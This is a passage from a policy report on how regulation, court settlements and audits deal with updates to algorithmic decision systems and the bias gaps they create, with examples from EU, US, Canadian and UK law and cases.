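If a system continues to learn after launch, Article 43(4) exempts changes from a new assessment when the provider "pre-determined" them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A provider can therefore plan for monthly retraining without a new assessment each time. Schnurr reads the exemption as covering only changes within limits that the provider assessed in advance, but he also points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the scope of that first assessment. Article 43(4) does not mention separate limits for each group, so a plan could require overall accuracy to stay above 90 percent while allowing one group's error rate to double.

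For hiring, benefits and most other listed uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. So the company that would pay for a new assessment is also the first to judge whether a change requires one. Schnurr cites EU product guidance that lets a manufacturer leave out of the new assessment any tests on aspects the change did not affect. This risks missing uneven harm, because it can be hard to tell what a change affects. Few people would guess, for example, that new scanner software could change the advice given about elderly patients.

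Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, or if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. Deciding eligibility for public benefits is one of the Act's high-risk uses, so an office that began using an outreach score as a reason to refuse benefits could well become a provider. The original provider must then cooperate, for example by disclosing known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

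These provisions concern changes that someone makes to a system or its purpose, so neither the arrival of Covid-19 patients nor the growth of group B would count as a substantial modification. The Act's rule on fundamental rights impact assessments comes closer to covering such population changes. Before first using a high-risk system, public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that score borrowers, must describe the groups it is likely to affect and the specific risks to them. If the deployer later considers that any element "has changed or is no longer up to date", Article 27 requires it to update the information.

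This rule could cover a new region or language, but it depends on what the deployer "considers", and it requires updated information, not new tests. If group B grows from 10 to 30 percent of cases, an office could argue that the affected groups are still the same two. A better reading is that the specific risks have changed, because three times as many people in group B face wrongful investigation, but the Act does not settle this.

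### Plans agreed in advance and updated assessments

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI get approval for future changes along with the device. Manufacturers describe these changes in a predetermined change control plan. Slides from the FDA list its three parts as a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The protocol covers how the company will develop, test and introduce each change.

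Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours on scans. Its change control plan might allow yearly retraining on new scans if the new version finds at least as many tumours as the approved one in every listed age group. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains that the company could then retrain "without necessitating additional marketing submissions". Using the software on children, when the FDA had cleared it only for adults, would fall outside the plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that a change outside the plan can still require a new submission, as can most changes to the plan itself.

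This approach has a clear advantage over the EU's treatment of hiring or benefits systems, because a regulator examines the limits before the company relies on them. But the limits protect small groups only if the plan includes tests for those groups, and outsiders may be unable to find out whether it does. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits of past and current FDA submissions that found a persistent lack of the technical detail needed to evaluate changes.

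Canada requires federal departments that automate administrative decisions to complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that determines which safeguards the system needs. The version of the rule that the Government of Canada published in 2021 required an update only when the system's functionality or scope changed. By April 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required departments to review and update the assessment "on a scheduled basis, including when the functionality or scope" of the system changes. The current version also requires departments to approve the assessment.

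The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says that a significant modification calls for "a new and updated Algorithmic Impact Assessment". The department may also have to update its Gender-based Analysis Plus, which examines how a policy affects different groups. The word "scope" can cover a new purpose or a new region, but it fits less well when the same programme starts to receive different applicants. For that change, the department depends on the scheduled review.

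### Many changes that are each too small to count

All of these rules depend on a threshold for which changes matter, and a system can change a lot through small steps that each stay below it. Suppose the benefits office reviews an update only if it raises a group's rate of wrongful flags by more than one percentage point. If eight updates in a row each raise group B's rate by 0.8 points, the rate rises by 6.4 points without triggering a review.

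| Version | Group B wrongly flagged | Change from the previous version | Change from the approved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 14.0% | – | – |
| First update | 14.8% | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |
| Second update | 15.6% | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |
| Third update | 16.4% | 0.8 points | 2.4 points |
| Eighth update | 20.4% | 0.8 points | 6.4 points |

No single update triggers a review, although together the updates do slightly more harm to group B than the one bad update in the original example. The office might not detect the individual steps, because with 1,000 cases a month the standard error of group B's rate is about 1.1 points, larger than any one step. Alarm limits that adapt to recent data could make detection harder. Ferrario and Hatherley note that such limits are useful where conditions keep changing, but they can also adjust to a slow decline.

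The most direct remedy is to compare each new version with the one that the organisation originally approved. Ferrario and Hatherley do this in their rule for telling users about updates:

disclose the update if Δ(m₀, mᵢ) > ε

m₀ is the set of measurements at launch, mᵢ is the same set after update i, and Δ measures the distance between them, such as the sum of the absolute differences. The limit, ε, depends on the system. The same rule can trigger a review. With a limit of two points on group B's rate, it would do so at the third update. The rule works only if the measurements include group B's rate, not just overall accuracy.

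Comparison with the approved version becomes harder to interpret as conditions change. Suppose the office has kept a copy of the approved version, runs it on today's applications, and finds that it now wrongly flags 19 percent of group B. The eight updates then account for 1.4 points of the rise, and changes in the applicants or the rules account for the other 5 points. The office needs this comparison to find the cause, but it must still compare today's rate with the original 14 percent to decide whether the harm is acceptable, whatever the cause.

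An organisation can also set a limit on total change and review the system when the sizes of all its changes, whatever their direction, add up to more than that limit. This catches a system that changes a great deal but ends up near its starting point, with different people wrongly flagged along the way. It also leads to more reviews of harmless back-and-forth changes.

Schnurr suggests a periodic check on whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification. He offers this as an option for regulators to weigh against the extra burden, and argues that routine updates should generally stay exempt so that companies don't avoid improving their systems. CERRE, the think tank that published his paper, received support or input for the series from members including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from such an exemption. The argument still has merit, because a model that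 nobody dares to update can also harm people as conditions change. A quick subgroup test for every update, with a full review only when the cumulative limit is reached, would address much of the concern. The FDA's approach deals with the problem earlier. According to Brown and Szewczyk, a plan's impact assessment has to consider the changes together as well as one by one, though it covers only the changes in the plan.

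The combined effect of small changes is harder to assess when several organisations make them. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) describes a system that sorts emergency patients by priority. After an outbreak that mainly affects older people, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month and adds constraints to reduce differences by age. Meanwhile, the hospital's engineers make changes that the provider does not oversee. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that it is the same system, but many doctors disagree.

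Under Ferrario's test, a system remains the same if it keeps the same function, the same list of commitments on matters such as accuracy and fairness, and the same overall level of performance against them. By that test, the modified system in the example is probably a new one unless the provider had planned the changes. The provider has sold the system to twelve institutions, and if each makes its own modifications, each needs its own record of changes and its own copy of the approved version, because a test at one hospital would reveal little about the others.

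AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using other software, may change their behaviour without an update. An agent that stores memories of past tasks can behave differently from month to month on the same model. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements. An operator can make some of that drift traceable by saving the agent's approved state, including its memory, and regularly comparing how the saved and current versions handle the same tasks on behalf of people from different groups.

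## Scheduled reviews and duties to monitor in law

An organisation can overlook a change in its system or decide the change is too small to count. Some laws and court settlements therefore require monitoring whether or not anything has changed, or set a date for the next review. As of December 2026, few of them require measuring a gap between groups, and the one with the most precise targets applied to a single company.

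### Monitoring after launch under the EU's AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as hiring software, to run a "post-market monitoring system". In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

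It is unclear whether Article 72 requires providers to compare groups. The requirements include examining data for bias, but He and colleagues read those rules as covering only the data used to build and test a system. A provider could therefore track only overall accuracy and argue that it had complied. Article 72 sets no metric or limit, and Liu points out that it also does not specify what should trigger a review.

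Providers also depend on other companies for information. A hiring-software company needs employers to report whom they interviewed, and it may know little about the language model in its product. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff on a design that uses another company's model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up shortlists. The company that sells such a system is legally responsible for it but may be unable to get the technical information it needs to show compliance, before or after launch.

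The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans, with a list of elements to include, by February 2, 2026. The July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), removed that requirement so that providers can tailor monitoring to their own organisation. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027. Two companies selling similar hiring tools can therefore measure different things, which makes it harder for a regulator to tell whose tool is worse.

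The plan is part of the technical documentation, which authorities can inspect but the public cannot. Under Article 77, bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documents they need for their work through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products.

### Discrimination as a serious incident

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to that authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, and any "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", which can include illegal discrimination. The provider must report once it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement.

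The provider then has to investigate and correct the problem. Until it has told the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. For a gap between groups, that means keeping the faulty version and its logs before installing a fix. According to the law firm Freshfields, the provider's duties pass to the deployer if the deployer discovers the incident and cannot reach the provider, for example because the provider does not answer within 24 hours.

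These rules suit single events better than patterns. In the benefits example, the update widened the gap between the groups, but there was no particular day when an incident happened. Whether the gap is illegal may also depend on how the office justifies it. Because the 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of an incident, a provider that never compares the groups may never have anything to report.

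Guidance could settle when a statistical gap counts as an incident. The Commission published a draft in September 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported in summer 2026 that the final version had not appeared.

### When the EU duties start

Article 113 of the amended Act sets a general starting date of August 2, 2026, with exceptions. The exception for high-risk systems covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, so read literally, they have applied since that date. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, takes this view of AI in regulated products. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, gives later starting dates for incident reporting,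 December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and August 2, 2028 for regulated products.

The later dates fit the rest of the Act better, because the postponed sections contain the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and the requirements that a provider would monitor against. Article 111(2) also supports the later dates. Under it, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market when the postponed rules start only if the system's design later changes significantly. Every high-risk system in use in December 2026 was on the market before those rules start. Articles 72 and 73 are formally in force, but it is therefore hard to identify a provider that already has to comply with them. A court could still prefer the literal reading.

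The exemption in Article 111(2) will also matter after 2027 because, according to the amending regulation, it applies to a type and model of system. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling others of the same design without additional obligations. A private employer's hiring tool launched in 2026 could therefore stay outside the monitoring duties indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

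This exemption is based on the assumption that a system is safe if its design hasn't changed, yet in Cook County the disparity changed while the assessed values stayed the same. It also gives a provider a reason to delay a redesign that would narrow a disparity, because the redesign could make the whole Act apply to the system.

### New York City's annual audit

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, lets an employer use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares either selection rates or the rates at which candidates score above the median, by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The employer must publish a summary of the audit.

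The law goes further than the EU by requiring a published figure for each group. But it sets no limit on the gap between groups, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. It also leaves out age, so an audit could find nothing wrong with a tool that rejected older applicants, the harm alleged in the Workday case.

Compliance appears to be low. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may still have complied with the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software influences decisions enough to need an audit, and outsiders cannot easily check that decision.

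New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that New York City's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### Colorado's two acts

Colorado's 2024 act combined scheduled reviews with reviews triggered by events. As Liu summarises it, the act required an impact assessment when an organisation deployed a high-risk system, every year after that, and within 90 days of a substantial modification. An organisation that failed to notice a change, or denied that it was substantial, would still have had to reassess the system within a year.

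The state soon repealed that act. Its replacement, signed on May 14, 2026 and effective from January 1, 2027, drops the impact assessments and the duty to manage risk. It focuses on notice, explanations of adverse outcomes, and human review.

These rights may help a particular applicant more than an assessment kept on file would, because someone whom a system wrongly refuses can find out why and ask a person to reconsider. But the rights depend on people coming forward, and the appeals in Cook County showed how unevenly that can happen. An organisation could count the human reviews by group and compute the overturn rates described earlier, but it has less reason to do so if it doesn't have to complete an assessment.

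### Federal agencies and the retreat from disparate impact

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, binds US federal agencies. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, and monitor it for adverse effects, including possible violations of civil rights law. They had a year to comply or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

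The previous administration's 2024 memorandum required human review at least once a year and specific monitoring for discrimination. M-25-21 requires "periodic" review, so an agency can choose its own interval. Agencies may still monitor more thoroughly, but the minimum is lower and harder for outsiders to enforce.

Private companies' incentive to monitor comes largely from disparate-impact law, which can make a practice illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended the harm. An executive order in April 2025 directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion against the hiring guidelines and the EEOC's plan to rescind them, both described earlier, went further.

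This weakens a company's incentive to monitor its own systems. Measuring a gap costs money and creates records that a plaintiff's lawyers can demand. Measuring it also improved the company's chance of avoiding a federal investigation, but that benefit has shrunk. Private lawsuits still provide some pressure, as Workday's position shows. But people can't sue until they suspect that an algorithm treated them badly, so the incentive has probably fallen most for systems whose effects are hardest to see. This is an inference from companies' incentives, because a company that stops measuring a gap has no reason to announce it.

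### Numeric targets for Meta's housing advertisements

On June 21, 2022, the US government sued Meta, Facebook's owner, over its system for housing advertisements. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, this was the government's first case to challenge algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. It made three complaints:

- Meta encouraged advertisers to include or exclude people by protected traits such as race.
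- A tool for finding people similar to an advertiser's existing audience relied partly on those traits.
- Even among the people an advertiser had chosen, Meta's algorithms used those traits to help decide who saw the advertisement.

The parties settled the same day. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the highest the law allowed, as Reuters (2022) reported. That sum is small for a company of Meta's size, so the settlement matters mainly for the changes it required. Meta stopped using the similarity tool for housing advertisements and built a "Variance Reduction System" to address the third complaint.

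The U.S. Department of Justice defined variance as the difference in make-up between the people eligible to see an advertisement and those who saw it. This comparison is well chosen because it separates Meta's contribution from the advertiser's. If an advertiser picks an audience that is 70 percent men, only the difference between 70 percent and the share of men among those who saw the ad is attributed to Meta's algorithm.

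The parties measured variance by sex and by estimated race or ethnicity. For race, they used a privacy-enhanced version of BISG, the method based on surnames and addresses. The measure was the Earth Mover's Distance, which is the smallest amount of one distribution that has to move to turn it into the other. If a move between any two groups counts the same, it is

distance = ½ × sum over all groups of |share of eligible audience − share of actual audience|

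Suppose the eligible audience is 60 percent white, 20 percent Black and 20 percent Hispanic, and the actual audience is 66, 12 and 22 percent. The differences are 6, 8 and 2 points, so the variance is 8 percent.

The settlement gave the two sides until December 2022 to agree on targets and would have ended that month without an agreement. They needed a short extension, and their joint letter to the judge, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023), set three deadlines. The table gives the share of housing advertisements shown more than 1,000 times that had to stay within each limit.

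| Limit on variance | By April 30, 2023 | By August 31, 2023 | By December 31, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex: 10% or less | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex: 5% or less | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race: 10% or less | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race: 5% or less | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% |

A second set of targets, covering all housing advertisements shown at least 300 times, was slightly lower, ending at 90.2 and 78.3 percent for sex and 80.1 and 56.8 percent for race. Random variation is a good reason for the lower targets. If Meta shows an advertisement to 300 people picked at random from an audience that is half women, the variance will exceed 5 percent about one time in twelve, but with 1,000 people it would almost never do so.

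The targets are unusually concrete, and the staged deadlines gave Meta time to improve the system. But the targets still leave room for harm, because even at the last deadline, 19 percent of the larger advertisements could reach an audience whose racial makeup differed from that of the eligible audience by more than 10 percent. The measure can also miss large losses for small groups. If the eligible audience is 10 percent Black and the actual audience is 2 percent Black, the variance is only 8 percent, even though Black users' share has fallen by four-fifths.

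Another weakness comes from counting advertisements one at a time. If every advertisement reached an audience whose Black share was 4 points too low, each would pass the strictest limit, even though together they would show a consistent pattern of exclusion. Averaging the signed differences would have revealed that pattern. BISG's errors may also have made the measured gap smaller than the real one.

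Meta had to report to an independent reviewer every four months, Liu notes, and the judge had the final say in disputes over the information Meta provided. The Clearinghouse's copy of the court docket, last updated in November 2025, ends with the judge's approval of the targets in January 2023. It contains no compliance results and no requests for the judge to resolve a dispute. One would expect no such requests if Meta met the targets, but Meta could also have missed them and the two sides settled the matter between themselves.

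The settlement's term was due to end on June 27, 2026. Liu's paper from November describes court oversight as running through June 2026 and mentions no extension. The joint letter tied the targets to the settlement's term, so Meta's duty to meet them and report on them would have ended with it. Meta would still have to obey the Fair Housing Act. The staged targets stopped rising in December 2023, but advertisers, users and the algorithm can all change after a final report, so a gap that reopened in 2027 could go unnoticed unless Meta kept measuring voluntarily.

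### One validation for SafeRent

SafeRent Solutions sells landlords scores for screening tenants. In November 2024, a Massachusetts federal court approved a settlement in *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*. As Liu describes it, the settlement requires a third party to validate any new screening score before SafeRent uses it.

A check before use can stop a bad score from harming any applicant, whereas Meta's reports could reveal a problem only after people had missed advertisements. It also costs less than years of reporting. But it has the limits of pre-launch testing that Amsterdam's pilot exposed. If rents rise or a different mix of people apply, a score that passed in one year may disadvantage a group two years later, and the validation requirement sets no date for a repeat check. The two remedies would work better together, with validation before each new score is used and regular group metrics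 while landlords use it.

### Fixed dates or the market's clock

The table compares the rules. Colorado's 2024 act is included because its replacement abandoned a useful design.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What they measure | What starts a review | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Performance and continued compliance | Not specified | The provider; authorities on request |
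| EU Article 73 | The same providers, sometimes deployers | Serious incidents, including illegal discrimination | An incident | Market surveillance authority; rights bodies where relevant |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers using automated hiring tools | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | A year since the last audit | The public |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Deployers of high-risk systems | Risk of discrimination | Deployment, each year, and substantial modification | The deployer; the attorney general on request |
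| Colorado's 2026 act | Organisations using covered systems | No impact assessment | An adverse outcome for one person | That person |
| M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Performance and adverse effects | An interval the agency chooses | Mainly the agency |
| Meta settlement | Meta | Variance by sex and estimated race | Every four months | Independent reviewer; the judge in a dispute |
| SafeRent settlement | SafeRent | Validity of a new score | A new score | Third-party validator |

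Each review starts on a set date, after a change to the system, or after someone is harmed. Liu objects that none of these rules requires an audit when the market that an algorithm prices shifts, although such a shift alone can change a disparity, as it did in Cook County's southern suburbs. Liu concludes that audits should run on "the market's clock, not the calendar's", and extends the argument to other outputs that stay fixed while prices move, such as insurance premiums and loan terms. Updates in these fields can be very slow. US mortgage lenders had to use credit-score models from the early 2000s until regulators approved replacements in 2022.

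The harm from waiting for a scheduled review is easy to estimate. In the benefits example, the update adds 60 wrongful flags a month in group B. If it arrives at a random point in the year, an annual review will come six months later on average, after 360 more people have faced a wrongful investigation. A review every four months would cut that to 120. An annual audit can also understate a recent increase because it averages over the whole year. If group B's rate rises from 14 to 20 percent halfway through the year, the annual figure is 17 percent.

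Fixed dates nevertheless have advantages that Liu understates. An organisation can budget for them and book an auditor, and a regulator can easily see whether a report is late. Nobody can avoid the review by arguing that conditions haven't changed enough. A year also allows time to collect evidence about small groups. At 50 cases a month, group B has 600 in a year, about twice the number needed to detect the update, while a review triggered by a sudden market movement might have only a few dozen recent cases to examine.

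Market movement is also harder to define outside property. A county assessor already has sale prices for every neighbourhood and can easily compare their growth. An employer has no such index for job applicants and would have to monitor the mix of applications instead. The evidence also comes from only one county, where a market trigger would not have caught every problem. A rule requiring large price movements might not have prompted a review in 2023, when the new assessed values in the cheapest southern neighbourhoods were too high because prices there had stalled.

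These objections are reasons to keep scheduled reviews, but they don't rule out adding others. A law could set a deadline for each review and let measured changes bring the review forward but not delay it. In Cook County, for example, the assessor could check every quarter how much prices had grown since the last review in the cheapest and most expensive fifths of neighbourhoods, and hold a new review once the two growth rates differed by 10 percentage points. Between 2017 and 2022, prices in the south of the county nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive, so this rule would have required a review well before 2022. Triggering a review of the 2023 values would have taken a third rule, like the one in Colorado's 2024 act, that requires a review after a substantial change to the system itself.

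## What happens after a trigger fires

A trigger only starts a review, in which the reviewers have to find out whether the gap is real, what caused it and whom it harmed. Someone then has to decide what to do. Suppose an alarm fires in the benefits example because the measured share of wrongful flags in group B has risen from 14 to 20 percent of cases, and nobody yet knows why.

### From an alarm to a cause

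A data fault is the quickest explanation to check. A new form might put people in the wrong group, or a file might contain the same cases twice. Reviewers can recompute the rate from the original records, compare the number of cases with the usual number, and reread a dozen of the flagged files. They should save the model, its settings and its logs before anyone changes anything, because a hasty fix can destroy the evidence. Finding a data fault ends the review only if the fault affected the monitoring alone, because the harm was real if the system also used the faulty data to score applicants.

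If the figures are right, either the mix of cases has changed or the system has started to treat similar cases differently. Both can produce exactly the same alarm:

| | Before | Only the mix changed | Only the treatment changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed share of group B | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Self-employed people wrongly flagged | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Employees wrongly flagged | 10% | 10% | 10% |
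| Everyone in group B wrongly flagged | 14% | 20% | 20% |

If only the mix changed, undoing the latest update would achieve nothing. The system has always handled self-employed people badly, and more of them now apply. When both things change at once, reviewers can split the rise exactly:

change in rate = Σ (change in share × average rate) + Σ (average share × change in rate)

Each sum covers all case types, and each average is of the before and after values. Whatever the split, 60 more people in group B face a wrongful investigation each month.

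### Finding the subgroup with FairTree

That table helps only if someone thinks of comparing self-employed people with employees. Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, presents a method that searches for the affected subgroup. It needs past cases with known outcomes and works as follows:

1. For each case, compute the error, which is the predicted value minus the actual one.
2. Sort the cases by one characteristic, such as age, and keep a running total of how far each error is from the average error. If errors have nothing to do with age, the total stays near zero.
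3. Repeat this with the squared errors, after removing any difference in averages, to see whether errors are more scattered at some ages.
4. Do the same for every other characteristic, split the cases where the evidence is strongest, and search again within each part until no significant difference remains.

The running total after k of n cases, with σ as the standard deviation of the errors, is

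W(k) = (sum of the first k errors − k × average error) / (σ × √n)

For a single test at the 5 percent level, W is significant if it is above 1.36 or below −1.36. Suppose risk scores are 20 points too high for the oldest 200 of 1,000 applicants and right on average for the rest. The average error is then 4 points, or 0.04, and the unscaled total after the youngest 800 applicants is −32. If σ is 0.45, W is −2.25, so the method would split the applicants between the youngest 800 and the oldest 200.

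The two kinds of error need different fixes. If a group's scores are too high or too low on average, which Debelak calls bias, changing how the model learns may help. If the scores are right on average but widely scattered, the model has probably learned too little about the group, and the organisation needs more or better data.

That second diagnosis needs care when the outcome is yes-or-no. Even a perfectly calibrated score has more scattered errors for people whose risk is near 50 percent than for people whose risk is near zero. A difference in scatter between groups may therefore reflect only different base rates.

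Debelak tested the method mostly on simulated essay grades. With 500 essays, the recommended version detected a difference of a quarter of a mark 91 percent of the time when the affected group had 100 members, but only 32 percent of the time when it had 50. In another simulation, boys and girls tended to choose different topics and only the topic affected the errors. The method raised an alarm in every run but correctly identified the topic as the cause in only 66 percent of them, so a split needs further investigation to establish the cause.

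A test on census data shows why exact values matter. Debelak added an error to the predictions for everyone under 25, and the method detected a problem related to age. When the ages were grouped into ten-year bands, the method placed the break at 35 instead of 25.

Once reviewers know which subgroup is affected, they can look for the cause by running the previous version of the system on the same cases. If the errors disappear, the update caused them. If the errors remain, reviewers should look at the applicants, the rules and the incoming data, changing one at a time to see which affects the scores.

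### Counting the people harmed and choosing a remedy

Suppose the update was the cause, and it has been running for four months. In that time the system wrongly flagged 800 people in group B, 240 more than it would have at the old rate. The increase of 240 measures the extra harm and is useful for deciding how urgent a fix is. But all 800 people went through a wrongful investigation, so any apology or compensation should cover all of them.

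| Remedy | Speed | Cost | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of affected cases | Days, if staff are free | Grows with every case | Reviewers may defer to the system or add their own bias |
| Changed threshold | Hours | Low | Fewer wrongful flags usually means more missed cases |
| Retraining | Weeks or months | High | Can move the harm to another group |
| Restricted use | Days | Staff must handle the excluded cases | Excluded people may wait longer |
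| Rollback to the old version | Hours, if it still works | Low | Brings back the old version's faults |
| Shutdown | Hours | High if staff must take over the work | Whatever replaces the system may be biased too |
| Redress | Weeks or months | Compensation and staff time | Reaches only the people the organisation can identify, and prevents no new harm |

Rolling back the update is the fastest remedy, but it may not be the best. It would spare 60 people a month in group B from being wrongly flagged but wrongly flag another 90 in group A. If the errors are concentrated among the self-employed, a caseworker could instead recheck every flag on a self-employed applicant, in either group, before an investigation starts. That would keep most of the update's benefit while the developers work on a permanent fix.

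Reviewers then have to check the remedy on cases that nobody used to design it, for every subgroup and for metrics it was not meant to improve. The earlier evidence on updates showed that a change that helps on average can still widen a gap between subgroups. Reviewers should also write down what result would count as failure and when they will check live data for it.

### When correcting a model's outputs backfires

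One popular fix is to keep the model unchanged and set a separate cut-off for each group, though discrimination law may forbid this. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, published in September 2026, tested this fix in eight evaluations in fields such as criminal justice, lending, health care and education. It measured the gap between the highest and lowest group selection rates.

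The correction narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset where the gap started above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it started below 5 points.

| Data and model | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Law school, gradient boosting | 35.1 points | 3.0 points |
| Farm loans, gradient boosting | 0.9 points | 3.1 points |
| Criminal justice, logistic regression | 54.5 points | 71.4 points |
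| The same, without groups under 30 people | 38.5 points | 18.7 points |
| Student results, random forest | 23.5 points | 36.3 points |
| The same, with cut-offs chosen on fresh cases | 23.5 points | 0.7 points |

The last four rows explain most of the failures. The criminal justice test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and groups this small determined the overall gap. The random forest had almost memorised its training cases, so cut-offs chosen on those cases didn't suit new ones. With one check or the other, all five failures among the large gaps became improvements.

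A correction can close the gap between groups and still cause harm. One lending model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest-income quarter of borrowers as for the highest. After the correction, the two rates were almost equal, but the model predicted default for about 40 percent of borrowers at every income level, up from under 4 percent. The actual default rate was 20 percent. The correction also changed what the cut-offs were optimised for, so the fairness requirement may not have caused the whole rise.

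The evidence for leaving small gaps alone is weak, because it comes from only four combinations in two lending datasets, and one of the three increases was only 0.1 points. Five of the 14 combinations with large gaps also used the same law school data, and none of the tests involved a live system. The tests give stronger support for checking results on fresh cases and setting aside tiny groups, since doing so often changed the verdict. Those groups still need protection, but it should come from reading their files rather than tuning a cut-off to a handful of people.

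### Amsterdam stops its pilot

Amsterdam chose its metric, the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, to spread needless investigations evenly. On another metric, the share of flags that were wrong, the first model instead disadvantaged Dutch applicants, at about 40 percent compared with 33 percent for non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports found that correcting the bias against migrants widened this gap. The live pilot then revealed the reversed bias described earlier.

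Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the project's staff did not think the results were necessarily a reason to give up, and that its manager wanted about 12 more months of testing. But Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

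The staff had a statistical point, because the 22 percent excess for women could have been chance. The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. If half came from women and the model wrongly flagged 14 percent of men, the excess would be about 3 percentage points, or 1.7 standard errors. But the model was also flagging more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding real problems, so the city had little benefit to weigh against the risk.

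After stopping the system, the city went back to caseworkers, who by its own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. By mid-2025 it had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. An organisation that shuts a system down should keep measuring the same gaps in whatever replaces it.

### British police restore a biased setting

British police forces use software to search about 19 million custody photographs for faces that match a suspect's. The software returns possible matches above a confidence threshold, and officers review them. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (2025) to test the software's accuracy and its performance across demographic groups. At one low threshold, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the rate of false matches was 0.04 percent for white people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5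 percent for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4 percent for men and 9.9 percent for women.

Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports, based on internal documents, that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were losing investigative leads, and their complaints led to the order's reversal the following month.

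The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports roughly 25,000 searches a month, so that fall would mean 10,500 fewer searches a month with a possible match. Forces had a real interest in keeping those leads, but the figure includes wrong matches. A proper review would have taken a sample of the lost leads, checked how many had identified the right person, and compared the results by group.

The Home Office relied on human checks to keep the bias from influencing investigations. It also bought a replacement algorithm that it said could run without significant demographic differences, and planned to test it in early 2026. Police had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match. Police and crime commissioners said the lack of evidence of harm was "more by luck than design"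 (APCC, 2025).

A year later, the police inspectorate found that the human checks were uneven, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and some made too few further enquiries before acting on one. The algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

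### The welfare department keeps its system

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to pick out claims for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for fraud checks. An internal fairness analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whose claims the model selected. The department released the analysis under freedom of information law, and the Guardian reported on it in December 2024.

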